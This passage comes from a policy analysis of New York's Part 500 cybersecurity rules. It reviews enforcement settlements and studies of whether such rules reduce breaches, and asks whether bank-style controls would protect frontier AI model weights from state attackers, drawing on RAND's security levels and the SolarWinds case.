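The Department's other findings are more convincing. Delta Dental had no adequate policy for deleting customer data it no longer needed and no written incident response policy, according to Willkie (2026). The company also reported the theft late. Deleting old files would have left the attackers less to steal, though it would not have kept them out. Crowell's *NYDFS Ramps Up Health Care Cybersecurity Enforcement With $2.25 Million Settlement* adds that complying with HIPAA, the federal health privacy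 law, does not satisfy Part 500.

**Order Express** transfers money and is small enough for the limited exemption. In September 2022 its staff noticed that some servers were not connecting properly. The cause was ransomware, which had encrypted just over half of them. The firm told the Department, which opened an investigation.

Order Express assessed its risks every year. According to Orrick's *NYDFS settles with money transmitter for $250K over alleged cybersecurity regulation violations* (2026), the assessment covered operational and technology risks but not the specific cyber threats the firm faced or whether its existing controls were adequate. The firm's policy on installing security updates covered only a few of the third-party programs it used. The Department concluded that this left the firm exposed to known flaws, which does not mean the attackers used one.

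The $250,000 penalty reflected the firm's size, its cooperation and the repairs it had made, but it was still heavy for such a small business. Data Protection Report compares it with the exemption's revenue ceiling of $7.5 million. The penalty was 3.3% of that ceiling, so it was at least 3.3% of the firm's actual revenue. *Rocket Mortgage agrees to pay New York $6.75M in cybersecurity penalties* (LaMantia, 2026) reports that Mr. Cooper, a mortgage company, lost data on 14.7 million people. Mr. Cooper's $4.75 million penalty comes to about 32 cents per person.

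### Delay, missing MFA and what starts a case

Enforcement has slowed. In the five breach cases that the Department settled in 2021 and 2022, the order came one to two and a half years after the last attack. Since November 2023 the delay has usually been three years or more, and only PayPal's case took close to two. The delay was almost four years for Healthplex and Order Express, and more than five for Rocket.

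Firms sometimes fix their problems before the Department penalizes them. Order Express had done so before it settled, and Rocket had written procedures for disposing of data by December 2020, according to Data Governance Signal's *NYDFS settles with Rocket Mortgage and Mr. Cooper for $6.75m*. But other firms learn what the Department will punish mainly from published orders, and those now describe events several years old. The attack on Order Express came two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. On that timetable, a frontier developer would be penalized several model generations after a theft.

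At least seven of the 14 settlements that followed an attack involved missing or incomplete MFA. That fits Goodwin's observation in 2022 that MFA was at the top of the Department's priorities. MFA comes up this often partly because it is much easier for an investigator to prove that a login page lacked MFA than that a risk assessment was too general.

The failures were often gaps in coverage at firms that already used MFA. Healthplex and Rocket both lost MFA on some accounts when they changed email systems. At Mr. Cooper, callers posing as employees persuaded the IT help desk to give them temporary passwords, then reached a remote-access tool that didn't require a second factor. Attackers also got past working MFA at Rocket. In three of six email break-ins that LaMantia describes, employees approved the login request that the attacker had triggered.

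Breaches that came to light without an examination led to 12 of the 19 settlements, and examinations seem to have led to the other seven. Without the three cryptocurrency cases, breaches account for 12 of 16. Even these figures overstate how often examiners act before an attack, because at Residential Mortgage Services and Rocket they found breaches that the firms had not reported. The Department learned of six incidents at Rocket only during an examination in October 2021. Insurance Journal's *New York Fines Rocket Mortgage and Mr. Cooper $6.75M for Cybersecurity Violations* (2026) puts the number of late reports at seven, some of them more than a year late.

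Only two settlements, those with bitFlyer and OneMain, were purely about cybersecurity and did not centre on a breach. Together the two firms paid $5.45 million, less than 4% of the total. The settlements understate examiners' preventive work, because examiners can make a firm fix a weakness without a public penalty. Still, firms that have avoided a breach have had little reason to fear a fine.

### Who the attackers were

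The Department rarely identifies the attackers in these cases, but their methods and aims resemble those of ordinary criminals. Phishing, the most common method, takes little skill or money. PayPal's attackers tried passwords stolen elsewhere, and the people who abused the quoting tools wanted identities for benefit fraud. On RAND's scale, most of these attacks are the work of amateurs (OC1) or opportunistic professionals (OC2). Anyone could read First American's documents without breaking in.

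The attacks on Carnival, Order Express and Mr. Cooper may have involved organised gangs, which would put them nearer OC3. The most capable attacker in these cases was Clop, the extortion gang behind the theft from Delta Dental. It had found a previously unknown flaw in widely used software and exploited it against many organisations at once.

None of the settlements attributes an attack to a foreign intelligence service. State spies may have broken into New York's financial firms without anyone noticing, and such a break-in would be less likely to lead to a settlement than a ransomware attack, which victims notice because the attacker demands a ransom. The Department's enforcement record therefore contains no known test of Part 500 against an OC4 or OC5 attacker.

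### Does the Department punish the victims?

Critics object that the Department fines firms that criminals have already harmed. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Two Settlements Show NYDFS' Hidden Power to Use Other States' Breach Laws* criticised the Department's readiness to penalise firms for small email break-ins "without evidence of actual harm". The order against National Securities barred the firm from using insurance to pay its penalty. Hindsight is also a problem, because investigators who know how an attacker got in can nearly always find a control that might have stopped him.

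The Department answers that the failures were basic and that it had warned firms about them. This is persuasive for OneMain, a consumer lender. OneMain kept important passwords in a shared folder called "PASSWORDS", and some administrator accounts still had their default passwords, according to JD Supra's *DFS Announces Consent Decree*. Its own auditors had pointed out several of the problems. Healthplex has little excuse either, because the rules had for years required MFA for remote access and the firm already knew how to use it.

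The answer is weaker for the auto insurers. The Department warned the industry about the quoting tools in February and March 2021, but Appel (2025) dates the attacks only to 2021, so we can't tell whether each insurer lost data before or after the warnings. For Delta Dental, the warning came too late to prevent the theft, and the fair complaints are about the files it kept and its late report.

On the whole the Department has the better argument, because in most cases it could identify a cheap, well-known precaution that the firm had omitted. The stronger criticism is that fines depend too much on luck. Two firms can make the same mistake with their email, and the one that criminals happen to target pays millions while the other usually pays nothing. Punishing the weakness itself would be fairer and would give firms a reason to fix it before an attack. Section 500.20 already allows this,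 since a material lapse of 24 hours is a violation even if nobody exploits it. To enforce the rules this way, though, the Department would have to rely much more on examinations than it has so far.

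## Did the rules reduce breaches?

The rules probably reduced breaches a little, though the evidence is thin. The Department's settlements don't show whether the rules worked, because most involve firms that had already lost data. Measuring the effect requires an estimate of how many breaches New York's financial firms would have had without Part 500, and only one study seems to have tried to make one. It found about 27 fewer breaches in the year after the rules. That number is believable, but several things other than the rules could have produced it.

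### The one direct estimate

The estimate comes from Grindal's *What Work?*, a 2021 doctoral dissertation at Georgia Tech. Grindal compiled the breach reports that state laws require organisations to file and used them to test four policies. These were Part 500, the Massachusetts Data Security Law, the HITECH Act (a 2009 federal law that added breach notification to the health privacy rules) and the Federal Trade Commission's case against the hotel chain Wyndham. The Commission brought that case under its general power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. All four push organisations to run a security programme and threaten penalties if they don't.

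Grindal used a method called segmented time-series regression. It fits one line to the number of breaches before a policy and another to the number afterwards, then checks whether the line drops or tilts where the two meet. The usual equation is:

breaches in month *t* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *D* + *d* × (months since the policy began) + error

Here *a* is the starting level and *b* is the trend before the policy. *D* is 0 before the policy and 1 after it, so *c* measures any sudden change and *d* any change in the trend. Suppose firms had been reporting a steady 20 breaches a month, and the number fell to 18 when the policy began and stayed there. Then *c* would be −2, and the estimated effect would be 24 fewer breaches in the policy's first year. Grindal also adjusted for the phases in which each policy took effect and for reporting requirements.

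Of the four policies, only Part 500 had a detectable effect. Grindal suggests that differences in scope, content and penalties may explain why. That is plausible, since Part 500 specifies more controls than most data laws do and makes firms sign a statement every year. Penalties are less likely to explain an early fall in breaches, because the Department had not yet charged anyone and firms faced only the threat of a fine in the first year. The Massachusetts law also aims to create security programmes, so its lack of a detectable effect is some evidence against the view that such programmes prevent breaches.

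### How far to trust it

A segmented regression alone can't separate a policy's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time. Researchers usually address this with a comparison group, such as financial firms in a state without similar rules. If breaches at those firms fell as well, New York's rules probably weren't the cause. Grindal's abstract mentions no such group, so it is safest to assume the study compared New York's firms with their own past.

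A randomised trial would avoid the problem, but nobody had proposed one for a cybersecurity policy when *Natural and Quasi-Natural Experiments to Evaluate Cybersecurity Policies* (Dean, 2017) reviewed the options. Dean recommends studies like Grindal's as the practical alternative, but warns that they can mislead when lawmakers act in response to what the study measures. If a government passes a rule after an unusually bad year, some of the later improvement may just be a return to normal.

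In 2016, just before Part 500, New York's Attorney General received over 1,300 breach notices, 60% more than in 2015, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *NY Attorney General Announces Record Number of Data Breach Notices in 2016* (2017). The Department began working on its rules before that jump, so it wasn't simply reacting to it. The figure also covers every sector, and financial firms may have fared better than the rest.

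Testing four policies at once raises the chance of a false positive. Under the conventional threshold, a policy with no effect has a 5% chance of appearing to have one. If four such policies are tested independently, the chance that at least one appears to have an effect is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. It is about 10% if we count only false findings of a *fall* in breaches. A common correction would lower the threshold for the New York result from 5% to 1.25%. Grindal's abstract gives neither a significance level nor a margin of error for the 27, so we can't tell from it whether the result would pass.

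Changes in reporting could have pushed the number either way. Part 500 added a duty to tell the Department about serious incidents, which should have made firms look harder for breaches and raised the count. A fall despite this would strengthen Grindal's result. But the rules also made reporting a breach riskier, because a report could start an investigation. Some firms did keep quiet, including Residential Mortgage Services and Rocket. The effect is so small that a few dozen silent firms could account for all of it. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes the same weakness in studies of how breaches affect share prices. Breaches that firms never announce are missing from the data, and new disclosure laws change which ones they announce.

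The timing is also a little odd. Firms had at least a year and a half to comply, as Fortune (2017) reported when the Department issued the final rules, although some duties applied sooner. A fall in breaches in the first year would therefore have to come largely from firms that acted before their deadlines, as large banks may well have done. The case that the rules reduced breaches would be more convincing if breaches had fallen further as each group of duties took effect.

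The estimate covers only one year, and no later study of Part 500 seems to extend it. A new study could test for effects around the 2023 amendment and its staggered deadlines. Grindal also points to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners' model law for insurers, which resembles Part 500. States that adopted it at different times could serve as comparison groups for one another.

A reduction of 27 breaches is hard to judge without knowing how many the firms would otherwise have reported. It equals only about 2% of the notices that the Attorney General received in 2016, but most of those notices presumably came from organisations that the Department doesn't regulate. The reduction would be about a fifth if financial firms filed a tenth of the notices, and 8% if they filed a quarter.

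If breaches happen independently and firms report about 130 a year, chance alone will typically make the totals for two successive years differ by about 16. At 325 a year, the typical difference is about 25, which is almost as large as Grindal's estimated effect. Chance also affects a regression that uses many years of data, though less than it affects a comparison of two years.

Grindal's result makes it somewhat more likely than not that Part 500 prevented some breaches in its first year, but it is too weak to estimate how many. Grindal also concludes that the effect does not carry over to other settings and is not a satisfactory answer to identity theft and fraud.

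### Evidence from similar federal rules

Federal law required financial firms to protect customer data long before New York did. The federal Safeguards rules make a firm write a security programme, assess its risks, test its defences and oversee its suppliers, much as Part 500 does.

Dinerman's (2024) Old Dominion University dissertation, *A Quantitative Study Assessing the Impact of Financial Sector Safeguards Rules*, compared publicly traded financial companies with companies in other sectors from 2005 to 2020. It used difference-in-differences, a method for testing whether the gap between two groups changed after a rule applied to one of them. Dinerman found statistically significant differences in both the likelihood and the severity of successful breaches, and interpreted them as qualified support for regulating security.

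This result is encouraging, but the main Safeguards rules took effect in 2001 and 2003, before the data begin, so it isn't clear what the "before" period would be. Financial companies also differ from others in ways unrelated to these rules. For example, a bank loses money directly when thieves get in, so it had reasons to spend on security long before anyone required it. Dinerman's abstract reports no effect sizes, so we can't compare the result with Grindal's 27.

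Thaw (2014), in *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation*, asked whether rules that require a management process, like the federal rules for finance and health care, work better than rules that prescribe specific measures. Thaw counts state breach notification laws as prescriptive because they generally excuse a firm that encrypted the stolen data, which in practice amounts to a requirement to encrypt. When those laws spread in the mid-2000s, finance and health organisations were already under process-based rules and most others were not.

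Thaw used data on 2,107 American breaches from 2000 to 2010, which volunteers had compiled mostly from news reports and public records. Of these, 810 were at the already regulated organisations and 1,297 at the rest. Reports in both groups rose as the notification laws spread, peaked around the summer of 2008 and then declined. After the peak, the monthly count fell by an average of 0.59 each month among the previously unregulated organisations, and by only 0.15 among the regulated ones.

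Thaw concludes that the process-based rules made things better, though one might conclude the opposite. Thaw reasons that if every organisation has the same incentive to improve, and there is a limit to how much it can improve, those that already have good security will improve more slowly. On this basis, Thaw suggests that the two kinds of rule together may be up to four times as effective as prescriptive rules alone.

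The fourfold figure is not very reliable. We would expect a slow decline from organisations that were already good, but also from organisations that weren't improving. The decline in the regulated group was so slight that it could easily be chance (p = 0.12), which Thaw attributes to a few unusual months. The unregulated group also had more breaches to begin with, so part of the gap reflects its size. Thaw acknowledges that the ratio changes with the date chosen for the peak, though he found a slower decline in the regulated group every time. The study is still useful for Part 500, which combines the two kinds of rule, but it only weakly supports combining them.

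### Do the required controls work?

Another approach is to set the law aside and test whether firms with more security controls have fewer incidents. In raw data, they usually have more. Firms often buy security after an attack, and the firms most attractive to attackers have the most reason to buy it.

In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues used an official Israeli survey from 2020–21 that asked firms which of 20 controls they used and whether they had to handle a cyberattack in the past year. They analyzed 993 firms that knew about a security guide the government had issued in 2017. In a simple regression, firms with more controls had more incidents.

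Gandal and colleagues then used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects incidents only by affecting whether a firm adopts controls. Their instrument was whether a firm said it had fully implemented the 2017 guide. The guide came out well before the year studied, so firms that followed it probably had their controls in place before any attack that year. The analysis uses only the differences in controls that are associated with following the guide.

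The result reversed. The study looked at six basic controls: strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor login, malware detection, software its maker still supports, and encryption. For the riskiest firms (large ones with high revenue that sold online and used cloud services), having all six cut the estimated chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. Going from 13 controls to 18 cut it from 81% to 58%. Part 500 addresses all six in some form, so this is probably the best evidence that its requirements are worthwhile.

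The estimate is imprecise, though. Its p-value is 0.09, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 81 percentage points to an increase of 5. The survey left out financial firms. It also counted attempts that the security team stopped as "incidents", so the study doesn't measure successful thefts.

The study's instrument may also be a problem. Among firms that had all six controls, 47% of those that had fully implemented the guide reported an incident, against 65% of the others. Gandal and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, since the others may have added their controls after an attack. But the firms that followed the guide may also have run the same controls more carefully. In that case, the study attributes to the controls an effect of the firms' general diligence, which a regulator can't create by issuing a rule.

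Other research suggests that diligence matters a great deal. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviewed 18 studies of real organisations, 11 of them from industry. It found that the most effective measure was reducing the number of ways into a firm's systems, for example by closing unused network connections, followed by installing security updates quickly. One insurance study in the review found that firms using software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim.

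The results for MFA were mixed. A study of Microsoft accounts found that MFA cut the risk of a takeover by 99%. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared 11 controls across whole organisations, MFA was associated with the smallest reduction in claims. The review suggests that firms lose some of the benefit when they apply MFA unevenly. The gaps in MFA coverage at Healthplex and Rocket fit this explanation, and the 2023 amendment targets this weakness.

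The review concludes that requiring specific controls is unlikely to reduce risk, because results depend more on how a firm runs a control than on whether it has one. The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong, since the studies compare firms with better and worse security, not firms with and without a mandate. A regulator can also check how well a control works, as Part 500 tries to do with yearly penetration tests. But the review gives reason to question the Department's priorities. The Department's settlements have concentrated on missing MFA, while its rule on security updates, which seem to matter more, requires only "timely" repairs.

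### Adoption, breaches and harm

A rule can succeed in getting firms to adopt controls without reducing breaches, and it can reduce breaches without reducing harm.

The evidence is strongest for adoption. After the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, nearly two-thirds of respondents to a British government survey said they had changed how they operated because of it. *The Effects of Privacy Regulation on the Supply of Stolen Data* (Frailey, 2024) reports that all of those had changed their cybersecurity policies or practices. Counting the annual certifications under Part 500 would overstate adoption, because some, including Healthplex's, were wrong. Thaw interviewed security chiefs at nine large organisations and found that vague legal standards made it hard for them to justify spending on security, which suggests that specific requirements like Part 500's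 should help adoption.

Grindal's estimate covers reported breaches. Besides its other weaknesses, it counts every breach equally, so the theft of one broker's mailbox adds as much to the total as a breach on the scale of Mr. Cooper's.

There seems to be no direct evidence that Part 500 reduced harm, and Frailey's study of the GDPR shows why we shouldn't assume it did. The study used a security company's data on stolen records traded online between 2017 and 2023, so it didn't rely on firms reporting their own breaches. The number of traded breaches from countries under the GDPR fell by about 60% relative to countries outside it. But the total number of stolen records did not fall detectably, because the average breach eventually became nearly 70% larger.

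Frailey's explanation is that the law made small targets hardly worth attacking, so thieves concentrated on bigger ones. The British survey is consistent with this. Organisations with fewer than 50 staff made up 95% of reported breaches in 2017 and only 48% in 2022, while the share of those with 250 or more rose from under 1% to about 24%. If Part 500 had a similar effect, Grindal could be right about the 27 breaches, yet New Yorkers might still have lost just as much data. Research on breach notification laws is also divided. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* found no reduction in breaches or misuse, while Kesari (2024) found fewer identity-theft reports in states that closed loopholes for encrypted data.

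### Why the data can't tell us about spies

Almost all of this evidence concerns thefts of personal data, mostly by criminals. State notification laws apply when an organisation loses information about the state's residents. If a spy copied a bank's trading software but no customer records, the bank generally wouldn't have to report the theft under those laws, so it wouldn't appear in data like Grindal's. A theft of model weights, however serious, wouldn't appear either unless the thief also took personal data.

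Breaches also can't be counted unless someone discovers them, and spies are less likely than extortionists to reveal themselves. An intelligence service would keep stolen data for itself, so Frailey's market records would miss the theft. The Israeli survey could include only attacks that firms knew about. The number of reported breaches could look the same whether Part 500 stopped many spies or none.

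A rule that reduces crime also may not reduce espionage by a similar amount. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* cites a study of Google accounts in which MFA tied to a device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing but only 76% of targeted ones. When a firm improves its security, criminals who want money can move on to an easier victim, which may explain some of the apparent success of security rules. An intelligence service that wants a particular model has far fewer substitutes, so it has more reason to keep trying.

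## Would bank-style controls stop a state from stealing model weights?

Bank-style controls probably wouldn't stop a state from stealing model weights. A developer that applied every Part 500 control to its weights could expect to keep out most opportunistic criminals, but an intelligence service would still have several good ways to steal them. Full compliance could plausibly bring a developer to SL2 on RAND's scale, while stopping a leading state's routine operations takes SL4. The controls are still worth having because every higher level builds on them, but there is a danger that people will mistake them for protection against states.

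### The routes to the weights

RAND scored each of its 38 routes to the weights for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means that a single operation has at most a 20% chance of success. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means a chance above 80%. The scores assume an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if stealing them takes other attacks too.

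The table gives the lowest and highest scores in each of RAND's nine categories.

| Category | What the attacker does | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised code | Exploits flaws in the developer's software | 1–4 | 2–4 | 4–5 | 5 |
| Stolen logins | Tricks staff, or finds or guesses passwords | 2–4 | 3–5 | 3–5 | 4–5 |
| Attacks on the access system | Breaks the software or encryption that decides who may enter | 1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 2–4 |
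| Ways around the main defences | Finds a badly configured system or a less secure copy | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 3–5 |
| AI-specific attacks | Attacks machine-learning software, or uses a model's answers to imitate it | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–5 | 3–5 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Taps lines, or picks up signals that equipment gives off | 1 | 1–2 | 2–4 | 3–5 |
| Physical access | Enters the building or plants a device | 1–2 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 2–5 |
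| Supply chain | Compromises a product or supplier that the developer trusts | 1–2 | 2–4 | 3–5 | 4–5 |
| Human intelligence | Bribes, blackmails or plants employees | 1 | 1–4 | 3–4 | 5 |

OC5 attackers score a 5 on 20 of the 38 routes. Nine routes score 1 for every class up to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, although RAND puts the number at eight in its text. These nine include planting an employee, evading guards and locks, and reading the signals that leak from equipment. A firm that plans only for criminals has little reason to defend against any of them.

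Strong defences in one category don't make up for weak ones in another. If a developer guards its main storage perfectly but leaves another copy of the weights on a research server, the thief will take that copy. States can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

### What each level requires

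The first two levels consist mostly of ordinary good practice. At SL1, a developer uses MFA, gives people only the access they need, and updates its software fairly often. At SL2, it also keeps the weights on servers instead of laptops, manages the encryption keys centrally, reviews its suppliers' security, and hires outsiders to test its defenses. RAND describes SL2 as doing the fundamentals everywhere. SL2 does not address insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at that level.

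SL3 is designed on the assumption that an attacker already has some access or ability the developer didn't expect. The developer therefore puts the weights on a few dedicated machines and lets staff use them only through software that makes copying difficult. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The developer also runs a programme to detect disloyal or compromised staff, and gives an elite outside team money, designs and source code to try to steal the weights.

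At SL4, the developer stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the most important points. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Confidential computing, in which a chip's hardware shields data even while a program uses it, protects the weights from an intruder who controls the rest of the computer. RAND also recommends four independent layers of security, because a state may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found.

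SL5 requires eight such layers. All copies of the weights except those that serve customers sit on a network with no connection to the outside world, and nobody enters the room unsupervised. In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible".

RAND's experts agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could do much to slow an OC5 operation. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. The claim that a developer needs SL4 to stop a state is therefore a reasonable reading of divided expert opinion, but it isn't established.

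### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, turned RAND's top security level, SL5, into draft requirements. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose participants include security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. The Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch within six months of deciding to.

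The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is an overlay, a set of controls that adds to SP 800-53, the security catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its web edition has 43 controls in 10 families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chain. A developer would also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. By contrast, an outline from NIST (2026) for one of its own AI overlays assumes that an organisation has only the catalogue's moderate baseline.

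Under the SL5 Standard, a developer would train and run its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. "Weight enclaves" inside that network would hold the weights and run only code that the developer has tested and signed. Each enclave would occupy a single building, and hardware would limit how fast data could leave the enclave.

Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and outbound data is capped at 100 kilobytes a second. A thief who used the whole allowance would need about 231 days to get the file out. At roughly four bytes a token, the cap would allow about 25,000 tokens of model output a second. A public service that produced 10 million tokens a second would need 40 megabytes a second, and at that rate a thief could copy out the weights in about 14 hours.

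Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave the network. Their main use case is a company whose models do AI research internally, and the public can't reach any part of the network they describe. A developer that sells access to the same model would need other protections for the copies that serve customers.

The first draft concentrates on facilities, hardware and staffing because a developer can't obtain them quickly. It bases its building requirements on US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms where people handle classified information. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, shielding must keep electronic signals inside, and wireless devices must stay out. Adding these protections to an operating data centre would be slow and expensive.

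Chips have an even longer lead time. The standard calls for AI chips that can prove what code they are running, encrypt the data they exchange, and keep the host computer from accessing them. Chipmakers have to include these features before they send a design for manufacture, so developers have to request them years before the chip exists. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor for some of this protection, and commercial designs generally don't account for physical attacks.

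Staff need vetting before they can run such a site. The standard sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. People at the top level go through interviews and reference checks, face new screening every 13 months, and work in pairs in the most secure areas. A company that does its own vetting can use only the records it may lawfully see. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be good enough without government help.

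Nobody knows whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attacks by a leading state. If they can't, developers would have to carry large transfers on physical media, which might rule out training one model across several sites. There is also no reliable way to detect malicious content hidden in the outside data that developers need for training.

### Part 500's controls against the same attackers

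Suppose New York required a frontier developer to apply Part 500 to its weights. RAND has not assessed Part 500, so the attacker classes below are inferred from where RAND places similar measures. They assume each control works as intended.

| Part 500 control | Level where RAND first lists something similar | Attackers it mainly hinders | What a state could still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access limits (500.7) | SL1 | OC1, OC2 and some insiders (OC3) | Recruit somebody whose job requires access |
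| MFA (500.12) | SL1 | OC1 and OC2 | Exploit a flaw that avoids the login |
| Encryption (500.15) | SL1 | OC1 and OC2 | Read the weights in memory while the model runs |
| Vulnerability scans and timely repairs (500.5) | SL1 | OC1 and OC2 | Use flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about |
| Yearly penetration tests (500.5) | SL2 | OC1 and OC2 | Use methods that commercial testers lack |
| Monitoring and training (500.14) | SL1 | OC1, OC2 and careless insiders (OC3) | Work slowly through a real employee's account |
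| Supplier oversight (500.11) | SL2 | OC1 and OC2 | Compromise a supplier that passed its review |
| Asset inventory (500.13) | SL2 | Nobody directly, though it helps the firm find forgotten systems | Steal a copy from a system on the list |
| Data disposal (500.13) | None for weights | Nobody, because the duty covers personal and health data | Steal an old copy |
| Incident and recovery plans (500.16) | SL1 | Nobody before the first theft | Keep what it has taken |

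A developer could comply fully with Part 500 and still fall short of even SL2. RAND's SL2 benchmark includes storage only on servers, physical security keys for sensitive access, and outside reviews. Part 500 doesn't require a firm to keep its most valuable files off laptops or to use such keys, and it lets a firm's own staff carry out the penetration tests.

A conscientious developer might also go beyond SL2 if its risk assessment identified foreign intelligence services as a likely threat. But Part 500 leaves that choice to the developer, so SL2 is the highest level a regulator could reasonably expect from compliance alone.

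The next table lists some of what RAND requires at higher levels that Part 500 does not.

| Subject | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies of the weights | Central storage on dedicated devices | Storage isolated from other systems | A completely separate network, except for production use |
| Outgoing data | Software interfaces that make copying hard | Hardware limits on the output rate | Hardware that disables most communication |
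| Staff | An insider-threat programme and approval by several people | Occasional integrity tests, and vetting of investors too | Supervision of everyone with access |
| Hardware | Careful choice of suppliers | Audited devices and confidential computing | Parts made in-house or by an extremely reliable supplier |
| Testing | An elite outside team that also simulates insiders | Repeated attempts to extract the weights | A continuing search for unknown flaws |
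| Independent security layers | Two | Four | Eight |

The most serious gap is the lack of limits on outgoing data. Part 500 concentrates on keeping intruders out, and its monitoring rules may help a firm notice one who gets in, but nothing in it physically prevents that intruder from taking a very large file. The omission makes sense for a bank, since a list of social security numbers is small enough to send over almost any connection. Model weights are so large that an AI developer can use limits on outgoing data to defend them, but rules copied from banking would leave that defence unused.

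### The SolarWinds test

The closest Part 500 has come to a test against a state is an espionage campaign discovered in December 2020. SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds' build process for Orion and, in February 2020, added a backdoor called Sunburst. SolarWinds then unknowingly sent Sunburst to about 18,000 customers in routine updates. At least nine federal agencies and roughly 100 companies suffered further intrusions. The security company FireEye alerted SolarWinds on 12 December, and SolarWinds told its customers the next day.

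The Department's *Report on the SolarWinds Cyber Espionage Attack*, published on 27 April 2021 according to Sullivan & Cromwell, covers 88 regulated firms that were using a vulnerable version of Orion on the day of the announcement. Of these, 36 had Sunburst. The other 52 had only Supernova, a second weakness that could also have let hackers in.

The firms reacted quickly. Within three days of the announcement, 34 of the 36 firms with Sunburst had removed it, and the other two had within six. Of the 52 firms with only Supernova, 47 had fixed it four days before SolarWinds announced it, because the news about Sunburst had already led them to disconnect or update Orion. All 88 checked their systems and logs for signs of an intruder. Part 500 may have helped, since it required firms to have incident plans, but organisations without such rules also had good reason to act on such prominent news.

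None of this prevented the intrusion. The infected updates went out between March and June, so Sunburst had probably been on the firms' systems for six to nine months before they removed it. Copying two terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours. If the firms had held model weights, the Russians would have had months to copy them before the firms' three-day response.

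No regulated firm reported that the hackers had used their access. This is little evidence of how good the firms' defences were, because other reporting indicated that the campaign had not targeted financial companies. The firms could also report only what they could see in their own records, and the hackers were skilled at avoiding notice.

Prompt software updates work against criminals, but they can't protect a firm when a state has hidden its attack in the update itself. All 36 firms with Sunburst had skipped updates from August and October that would have removed it. But 16 of the 52 firms with only Supernova had not updated Orion since 2019, and the Department accepts that this neglect may have protected them from Sunburst. Firms should still update promptly, since they are far more likely to face a criminal who exploits an old flaw than a spy who corrupts an update.

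Supplier oversight didn't help much either. Part 500 already required firms to assess the risks their suppliers posed (Arnold & Porter, 2021). Some firms had not classed SolarWinds as a critical supplier, even though Orion had privileged access to their networks. Classing it as critical would have been sensible, but even a careful review was unlikely to find a backdoor that SolarWinds itself didn't know about.

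After the attack, the New York State Department of Financial Services advised firms to assume that any supplier or any software they install could be compromised, and to add extra layers of protection around sensitive data. The thinking behind SL3 is similar. Once they knew about the problem, 21 of the 88 firms cut the affected systems off from the internet. Restricting Orion's internet access from the beginning would have made it much harder for the hackers to control Sunburst or take data out.

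### Is the baseline worth having?

The main argument for bank-style controls is that states use easy routes too. An intelligence service has no reason to use a rare software flaw if it can log in with a leaked password. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts about the theft of research know-how and found that several kinds of attack were feasible even for amateurs, including those that exploit exposed passwords and misconfigured systems. These attacks succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes.

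Closing the easy routes makes a theft harder and riskier. Each time a state uses an unknown flaw, it risks revealing the flaw and losing it for other operations. An intelligence service with many targets might move on to an easier one. RAND's experts also overwhelmingly agreed that well-built basic infrastructure matters, because a security team can't monitor or isolate systems it doesn't control.

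The extra cost may not deter a state much, however. RAND gives the example of a Chrome browser flaw that costs $500,000 to buy or develop. An intelligence service that already has the flaw pays far less to use it again, and even the full price is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

Critics can also point out that such rules haven't kept states out of other regulated sectors. RAND cites a 2023 US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies could penetrate and disrupt American critical infrastructure. It concludes that the requirements and resources in those sectors don't reliably stop foreign states. A developer that passed a bank-style audit might still tell its board, and perhaps the government, that its weights were secure. It might then put off ordering the buildings and chips that take years to deliver.

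Bank-style controls are worth having even if they risk creating false confidence, because RAND's security levels are cumulative and a developer at SL1 can't skip straight to SL4. The regulator could reduce that risk by requiring each developer to state which class of attacker its defences should stop, and by describing bank-style compliance as SL2 at best.

### Where developers stand, and how AI changes the attackers

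There seems to be no public, independent measurement of leading developers against RAND's levels. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" measures like those at the lower levels. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also worked on the RAND report, judged in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against a leading state's top-priority operations. Nevo also found that developers' published commitments fell well short of that standard.

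The leading developers are probably around SL2, with some SL3 measures in place. If so, a rule modelled on Part 500 would mostly require what they already do. It would be more useful for a smaller developer that had neglected the basics, or for keeping standards from slipping when a company rushes to release a model.

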